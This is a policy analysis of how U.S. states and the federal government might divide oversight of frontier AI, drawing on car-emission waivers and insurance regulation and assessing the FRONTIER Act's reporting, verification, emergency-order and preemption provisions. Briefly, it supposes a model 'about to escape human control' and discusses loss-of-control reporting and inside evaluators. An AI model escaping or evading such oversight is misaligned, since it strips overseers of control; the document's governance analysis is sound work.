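California set the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s because of the smog over Los Angeles. Carmakers opposed the limits, then argued that California was a special case. When New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own limits, carmakers asked for a national standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the industry had come to accept two standards but not more.

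In 1967 Congress overrode state emission standards for new cars but let California apply for a waiver to set stricter ones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) now handles these requests and must grant them unless California was arbitrary in judging its rules at least as protective as the federal ones, doesn't need them for "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or hasn't given carmakers enough time to comply at a reasonable cost. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly, and more than a dozen have done so.

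Under this arrangement, carmakers face at most two sets of standards, and other states can choose between them. If a state's voters want cleaner cars, their legislators can adopt California's standards without hiring engineers to write their own. But the state can't adjust those standards to local conditions, and its residents have no vote over the California officials who write them.

California also has its own laboratories, which did much to expose the Volkswagen emissions scandal. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University found that some Volkswagen diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in official tests. California's Air Resources Board retested the cars and didn't accept the company's explanations. In September 2015, while state and federal regulators were refusing to approve its new models, Volkswagen admitted installing software to cheat the tests. A second overseer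 helped because it could collect its own evidence instead of relying on the company's reports.

The waiver worked fairly smoothly for decades but became much less stable once California began regulating greenhouse gases. The EPA refused a waiver under President George W. Bush and granted it in 2009 under President Obama. The first Trump administration withdrew part of a later waiver in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. Carmakers plan new models years ahead, so these reversals took away some of the certainty that the system was supposed to provide. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen made a separate voluntary deal with California. The Justice Department investigated whether the four had broken antitrust law but dropped the case within months.

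In 2025 Congress voted to cancel an EPA waiver that let California end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035, under a rule that about ten other states had adopted. Republicans used the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel recent federal regulations without facing a Senate filibuster. The resolution passed the House 246–164, with 35 Democrats in favor, and the Senate 51–44. Trump signed it on June 12, along with two others canceling waivers for trucks.

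California and ten other states sued that day. They argued that a waiver isn't a regulation, so Congress couldn't cancel it this way. Congress's auditors and the Senate's parliamentarian had reached the same conclusion before the vote. The act bars an agency from reissuing a canceled rule in substantially the same form, so a future EPA may not be able to grant the waiver again.

The cancellation was still better authorized than the EPA's earlier reversals. Elected members from every state voted on it in public, and a rule covering so much of the car market would have affected workers in Michigan and buyers in Texas who can't vote in California. The procedure was the weakness, because Congress canceled particular uses of California's power to seek waivers with 51 Senate votes but left the general power in the statute, where changing it would normally take 60.

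### Insurance

States have kept almost all the power to regulate insurance. In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled that selling insurance across state lines was interstate commerce, which put decades of state regulation in doubt. Congress responded with the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which left regulation to the states. Federal law usually overrides conflicting state law, but under the act a federal statute doesn't override a state insurance law unless it specifically concerns insurance.

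State insurance regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which they founded in 1871. It drafts model laws, but each legislature can change or ignore them. It also keeps a shared financial database on insurers, so a small state doesn't have to analyze every national company by itself.

States have tended to regulate insurance more uniformly when Congress threatened to take over. After several large insurers failed in the 1980s, a House investigation led by John Dingell harshly criticized state supervision. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners then began accrediting states that met its standards for checking insurers' finances, and all fifty are now accredited. In 1999 Congress said it would set up a national licensing body for insurance agents unless a majority of states made their licensing uniform or honored each other's licenses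 within three years. Enough states did so in time.

States approve insurance policies less uniformly. More than forty have joined a compact that lets a company sell a life insurance policy in all of them after one approval. California and New York, two of the largest markets, haven't joined.

The record on independence is worse. In 2016 the Center for Public Integrity found that half of the 109 insurance commissioners who had left office in the previous decade went on to work for the industry. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners is a private organization that gets much of its money from fees insurers pay, and it isn't generally subject to public records laws. It also has some power over elected legislators, because a state that doesn't pass laws meeting its standards can lose accreditation. It can therefore shape state law without voters knowing it exists.

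California gives residents unusually good ways to contest decisions. In 1988 voters narrowly approved Proposition 103, which made the insurance commissioner an elected official and required insurers to get approval before changing home or car insurance rates. Consumers can challenge a proposed increase, and the insurer pays their costs if they contribute substantially to the decision. This gave voters more control over prices, but insurers can still stop selling new policies in the state. State Farm stopped taking new applications for home insurance in California in 2023, citing wildfire risk and construction costs, and the commissioner later let insurers charge more for expected disasters.

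Divided supervision also left state regulators with no authority over a risky part of AIG before the 2008 financial crisis. They supervised the company's American insurers, while a federal savings agency was responsible for the parent company. The federal agency also had authority over a separate AIG unit that had sold huge amounts of protection against losses on mortgage investments, but it failed to recognize the danger in time. When those investments collapsed, the federal government committed about $182 billion to rescue AIG.

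### Where frontier AI differs

The most obvious difference is that frontier AI has only five leading developers, while state regulators can divide up thousands of insurers, with each state taking the lead on those based there. Fifty states inspecting the same five developers would duplicate a great deal of work. Overseers that depend on fees would also be more exposed than the OCC was, because a single developer could provide a fifth or more of their income. States would find it easier to share what they learn, though, because they would all be asking about the same models.

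A second difference is how quickly the products cross borders. A reactor stays in one place, so Michigan's governor had an obvious reason to ask about the one near Detroit. Carmakers can ship one version of a car to California and another to Texas. A frontier developer can also block a feature in one state, but it trains one underlying model for the whole country. If thieves copy the weights, a state can't keep the stolen model outside its borders. This strengthens the case for national rules on training and security, but it doesn't make those rules easier for citizens to monitor.

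Rapid change is harder for either level to handle. Becoming an Agreement State takes about four years, and Congress took six years to narrow the mortgage exemption. A frontier model can be out of date in less than a year. If California had to wait for federal approval every time it updated a technical standard for AI, as it does for cars, the standard might be obsolete before it took effect. Duties that don't depend on a particular technology, such as reporting incidents or opening records to inspectors, should last longer. The 1957 requirement to publish the safety advisers' reports remained useful as reactor designs changed.

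## Which ways of dividing the work have been proposed?

The most detailed plan is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced in July 2026. It would put a federal office in charge of frontier safety, much as Congress did for nuclear reactors, but it would also let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules. Rival plans would leave states with either much less power or much more.

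### The June draft

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws, and the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model motivated Trahan.

A discussion draft in Congress would freeze state AI laws for three years in exchange for federal rules on transparency and outside audits. The failed 2025 moratorium would have lasted ten years. The sponsors hoped the shorter freeze and the federal rules would make preemption politically workable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

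*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two software and technology trade groups supported the draft, while Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO criticized its preemption of state law. Some industry groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), which still calls it Congress's best chance so far to act on AI.

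The freeze on state laws went well beyond catastrophic risk. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan said it would cover a California law that makes developers summarize their training data, and parts of another on watermarking AI content. The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills and moved frontier safety into the FRONTIER Act, which overrides state law on only three subjects. This change won Public Knowledge's support, according to Trahan's office. The new preemption is narrower than the freeze but has no end date.

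The July bill also omits the June draft's whistleblower protections, which included reinstatement and double back pay for employees who suffered retaliation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since retaliation isn't one of the three subjects.

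### What developers would have to do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers by size, and each tier also carries the duties of those below it:

- Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents.
- A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly compliance audit and disclose its owners.
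- A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire an independent verification organization.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. Within 180 days, the under secretary would have to take public comments and then set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. California's SB 53 has no such minimum. However, the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, and the bill doesn't require Senate confirmation.

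The reporting rules are much stronger than California's. A developer would have 72 hours to report a loss of control or a theft of model weights, even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, but each day counts as a new violation, so a company that published its framework 90 days late could owe up to $90 million.

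Verification goes further than the yearly audit, which checks whether a company followed its framework. The verifier judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. It must report at least every six months, and the government and the company receive the report at the same time, so the company can't soften it first. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy.

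Unusually, though, safeguards count as "good enough" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This lets a verifier approve a model that could speed up medical research despite some remaining danger, which seems sensible. But it also lets a company justify more danger by promising more benefit, and the people at risk may not be those who benefit.

Developers would choose their own verifiers. The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the industry and requires the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to report on that independence every year. It also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. Perhaps few firms would take the job without that protection, but it leaves the loss of a license as the main penalty for careless work.

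A more basic flaw is the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, which the under secretary may raise but not lower. Most Claude models released in 2026 were below the threshold, so some of the most capable models could fall outside the bill's rules until Congress lowered it.

### What state attorneys general would get

Any state attorney general could opt in to receive incident reports, summaries of internal risks and verifiers' reports. Those who opted in could sue developers for penalties and court orders. They could also ask the under secretary to review any redaction they thought excessive.

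The bill would help people outside the three states with frontier AI laws. No Ohio official, for example, now has a right to see a developer's incident reports. Under the bill, Ohio's attorney general could read them and sue the developer, without the legislature having to pass an AI law or hire engineers.

The federal government could still obstruct a state's lawsuit. A state suit stops if the US attorney general sues over the same violations, and it resumes if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. This keeps a developer from fighting the same case twice. But an administration that wanted to protect a company could file its own suit, pursue it slowly while the state waited, and perhaps accept a lenient judgment.

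### Emergency orders

Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power covers training and internal use as well as release, and works like this:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
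2. Within three days, the secretary sends the order and its basis to the commerce and judiciary committees of Congress.
3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction, the secretary must issue a final order with a written finding that gives the facts and reasons.
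5. The final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making a new finding, and must publish both the order and any renewal, with redactions where needed.

A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. It can challenge a provisional order in court only on the ground that the law or the secretary's authority is unconstitutional. Until there is a final order, the only hearing is before the secretary who issued the provisional one, or an officer the secretary picks.

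Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's export controls of June 2026 show how much this matters. If the act had been in force on June 12, Anthropic's two models had met the compute threshold, and Lutnick had judged the risk catastrophic, Congress would have had his reasons by June 15, three days before four House members wrote to ask for them. But his provisional order could have lasted until July 27, and he actually lifted the controls on June 30, so the episode would have ended before any judge could consider whether the evidence justified the order.

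The bill would do more to stop officials from improvising. Section 8 would be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit covers any action with that "purpose or effect", and a developer could sue over a violation. It might cover a request like the one that led OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, though officials would reply that the company had agreed.

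Officials could get around the rule in two ways. First, whether it applies depends on the government's reason for acting. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could say that an order was about espionage and had nothing to do with catastrophe. Second, the rule protects only models above 10^26 operations. The secretary would have no emergency power under the act over a powerful model below that threshold, but officials could still try export controls, as they did in June.

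### Section 9 and Trahan's revision

Section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States keep their general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for children and control over state purchasing.

The meaning of "new" is unclear. California could argue that SB 53's duties were already in force and so aren't new. The sponsors evidently meant the word to include them, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

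If the sponsors are right, the bill would override state rules before the federal ones took effect. Section 9 has no delayed start, so it would apply as soon as the president signed the bill, but large developers wouldn't need a federal safety framework for another year, and the government would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. A company that lost control of a model in the meantime might not have to tell any regulator. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that kept state duties in place until the federal ones began.

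Broadband Breakfast reports that on November 19, after the midterms, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with floor preemption, which would let stricter state laws stand. She hadn't released the full text by the end of November. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, note that the revision would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte hadn't signed on to the changes, though Trahan may go ahead without him.

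A federal floor would preserve less of current state law than it seems to. California's reporting rules, with their 15-day deadline and narrow definition of an incident, are weaker than the federal ones would be. New York and Illinois match the federal deadline but share California's definition. The floor would mainly protect stricter laws that states pass later.

Courts would also have to decide which law is stricter, and that isn't always obvious. Suppose a state required reports within 48 hours, but only when someone was injured. Its deadline would be shorter than the federal one, but it would cover fewer incidents. A judge could keep the state's deadline and discard its definition of a reportable incident, or reject the whole law. Companies would want to know which before deciding what to report.

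The bill may not get that far in its present form. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists its referral to two House committees on July 23 and no later action. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Unless the bill becomes law first, it will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. A member of the new Congress would then have to reintroduce it, and the Democratic majority could start from Trahan's version.

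### What would happen to a California shutdown power?

Suppose California enacts the emergency shutdown power that a state panel recommended in November. In 2028, state officials order a developer to switch off a model they believe is about to escape human control. The U.S. commerce secretary has seen the same evidence and decided not to act.

Nothing in the July text expressly stops California from issuing a shutdown order. Such an order isn't a disclosure, an audit or an incident report, and the rule that makes section 8 the exclusive means of restricting a model applies only to federal officials. The developer would argue that California's order conflicts with the federal scheme. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit that would have required airbags in a car, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices.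 The developer could say that Congress likewise left the secretary to weigh a model's benefits against its dangers.

California would answer that Congress listed three subjects and that shutdowns were not among them. That seems the better reading, but a court could easily disagree.

The state would also have trouble knowing when to use its shutdown power. Section 9 would bar two of the panel's other proposals, licensed testers during training and a 48-hour reporting deadline. California's attorney general could opt in to the federal reports, but no other state official could, including whoever held the shutdown power.

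Trahan's version would probably preserve the tester and deadline requirements, since both are stricter than the federal rules. It would also weaken the developer's argument about conflict, because Congress would have accepted that states may go further. But if her final text applies the floor only to the same three subjects, it still won't settle whether a state can shut down a model. Congress should answer that question explicitly, because otherwise judges would have to decide it during an emergency.

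California could not undo a federal order in either version. If the secretary shut down a model that state officials considered safe, it would stay off in California too.

### A single national rule, or none

The White House and many industry groups want one national rule. The White House's March framework asks Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" but keep general laws, such as those protecting children and consumers. It also opposes creating a new federal body to regulate AI broadly, preferring existing agencies and "industry-led standards" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*).

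Relying on existing agencies is reasonable for AI in medicine or banking, because those industries already have expert regulators. Frontier safety has no such regulator. CAISI tests models but can't require anything of developers, so this plan could remove the state frontier laws without replacing them.

Matt Schruers, who runs the technology trade group CCIA, told a panel on December 1 that what matters is a "harmonized national approach", not preemption "for its own sake", according to Keith. A strict federal rule could satisfy him as long as it was the only one. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that overriding state AI laws will take a bipartisan compromise. The midterms have made compromise more necessary, since Republicans will control neither chamber.

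At the other extreme, many state legislators want Congress not to limit their powers at all. The 203 who wrote against the June draft warned that companies would "weaponize such a provision in court" to attack other state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. The worry is fair, because even a narrow ban gives developers an argument to try in court, and a small state may drop a law rather than pay to defend it.

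Few of these legislators want states to do everything. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier bill died after the White House opposed it, signed the letter. On the December panel, he said states should keep authority over issues like children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them, then let courts resolve any direct conflicts.

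Leaving states free to regulate would not change federal power. A secretary could still withdraw a model by private letter, because no state law can limit what federal officials do. LawAI considers companies' lack of due process in such cases a serious problem that Congress should fix as soon as possible. Someone who supports strong state laws could want a federal statute for that reason alone.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans

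OpenAI favors what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that become the national standard. The plan needs no votes in Congress and removes most of the cost of differing rules. It is partly in place, since New York and Illinois copied much of California's SB 53.

However, matching laws across states has drawbacks. New York's RAISE Act became weaker partly because Governor Kathy Hochul wanted it to match California's law. When states use the same definition, any gap in it affects all of them, as the Hugging Face attack showed. A common standard also becomes harder to improve as more states adopt it. If California shortened its deadline to 48 hours, the others would have to change their laws too or give up the common standard. Reverse federalism would work better if the states agreed on a minimum and each remained free to exceed it.

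Anthropic wants a federal statute with narrow preemption. Its draft bill would override state law on roughly the same subjects as the FRONTIER Act. The two differ most in how they handle emergencies. Anthropic's bill would require officials to get a judge's order before blocking a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act without one and bars court review for up to 45 days.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

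Evaluators inside a company could see failed tests and internal use without depending on the company's summary. They might have noticed the irregular activity that OpenAI saw in May, two months before the public heard of any attack. The waiting period would give overseers time to react, but it would also delay a developer by two or three months in a close race. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these rules because it can afford to comply and a new competitor might not be able to. The FRONTIER Act's tiers are one way to limit that problem.

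### A state-federal compact

A compact is a binding agreement between states. The Constitution requires Congress to consent if a compact would increase the states' power at the federal government's expense. The federal government can also join a compact. Since 1961, for example, it has managed the Delaware River with Delaware, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania through a commission on which each member has one vote.

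A frontier AI compact could set up a similar commission with its own testers. CAISI could contribute technical staff, and the states could contribute their powers to demand documents and sue. Neither the president nor California could direct the commission alone. Federal members might also arrange security clearances for a few state officials, which would help with the problem that California's legislators couldn't read the federal framework.

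An interstate compact seems to have much less organized support than the other proposals. It would also be slow, because every member's legislature would have to pass the same text and, normally, any later change to it. The insurance regulators' compact still lacks California and New York, the two states that a frontier AI compact would need most. Voters might also find it hard to know whom to blame if the commission missed a dangerous model, since each governor could point to the other members.

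Looser cooperation would be easier. Congress could let states with qualified staff carry out some federal inspections, as it does for smaller users of radioactive material, or require federal testers to share serious findings with state attorneys general. The FRONTIER Act's opt-in already does a little of this.

### How the plans score

The scores below assume that lawmakers enact each plan as its supporters describe it. Those for Anthropic include Amodei's November proposals.

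| Plan | Authorization | Visibility | Contestability | Independence | Capacity | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Strong | Fair | Fair | Weak | Fair | Fair |
| Trahan's revision | Strong | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| White House national rule | Strong | Weak | Fair | Weak | Weak | Fair |
| Full state freedom | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Weak | Weak |
| Reverse federalism | Fair | Fair | Fair | Weak | Weak | Fair |
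| Anthropic's plan | Strong | Fair | Strong | Fair | Strong | Fair |
| State-federal compact | Strong | Fair | Weak | Strong | Fair | Fair |

Trahan's revision rates higher than the July text on independence because it keeps state regulators whom the president can't fire. Reverse federalism rates lower on independence than full state freedom, since companies would need to win over only the drafters of a single model law. The two plans that rely on states rate only "fair" on authorization because federal officials would keep restricting models under statutes Congress wrote for other purposes.

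Anthropic's proposal rates "strong" for contestability mostly because it protects developers. A citizen who thought the government should have blocked a model would have no more recourse than under the FRONTIER Act, and arguably less, because that bill lets state attorneys general sue. The proposal's capacity score also depends on the government being able to hire enough evaluators, which is doubtful given CAISI's budget.

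### Would any of them open up the NSA's tests?

No plan gets a "strong" rating for visibility, partly because none would require the NSA to tell the public how it tests frontier models. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention the NSA or the Defense Department. It excludes lawful federal activity from what it counts as catastrophic risk, and it lets a developer that supplies a model confidentially for national security reasons delay its public report until it releases the model more widely.

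The bill would still reveal some of the testing indirectly. If the commerce secretary restricted a model because of an NSA result, Congress would receive the basis for the order, in a classified annex if necessary. In a hearing, the developer would be entitled to all the information the secretary had relied on, and the bill makes no exception for classified material. But if the NSA tested a model and nobody restricted it, or if the developer quietly agreed to changes, the bill would require no report. Emergency orders also wouldn't go to the intelligence and armed services committees, which oversee the NSA.

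Two other federal proposals would change who does the work. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Senator Mark Warner, who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee from January, wants NIST to lead AI model testing. NIST, the civilian agency that houses CAISI, could publish far more than the NSA does, as CAISI did until this summer. A shutdown bill described by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu would have the homeland security secretary consult the director of national intelligence before acting. That would give the intelligence agencies more influence over the decision, but nobody else would learn what they had found.

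A compact whose state members hold security clearances could let officials from outside the federal government see the results, though federal agencies would still control the clearances. Amending the FRONTIER Act would be simpler. The bill already requires a yearly GAO report on the market for verifiers, and Congress could add a second yearly report, with a public version, on whether the NSA applies the same threshold to every developer.
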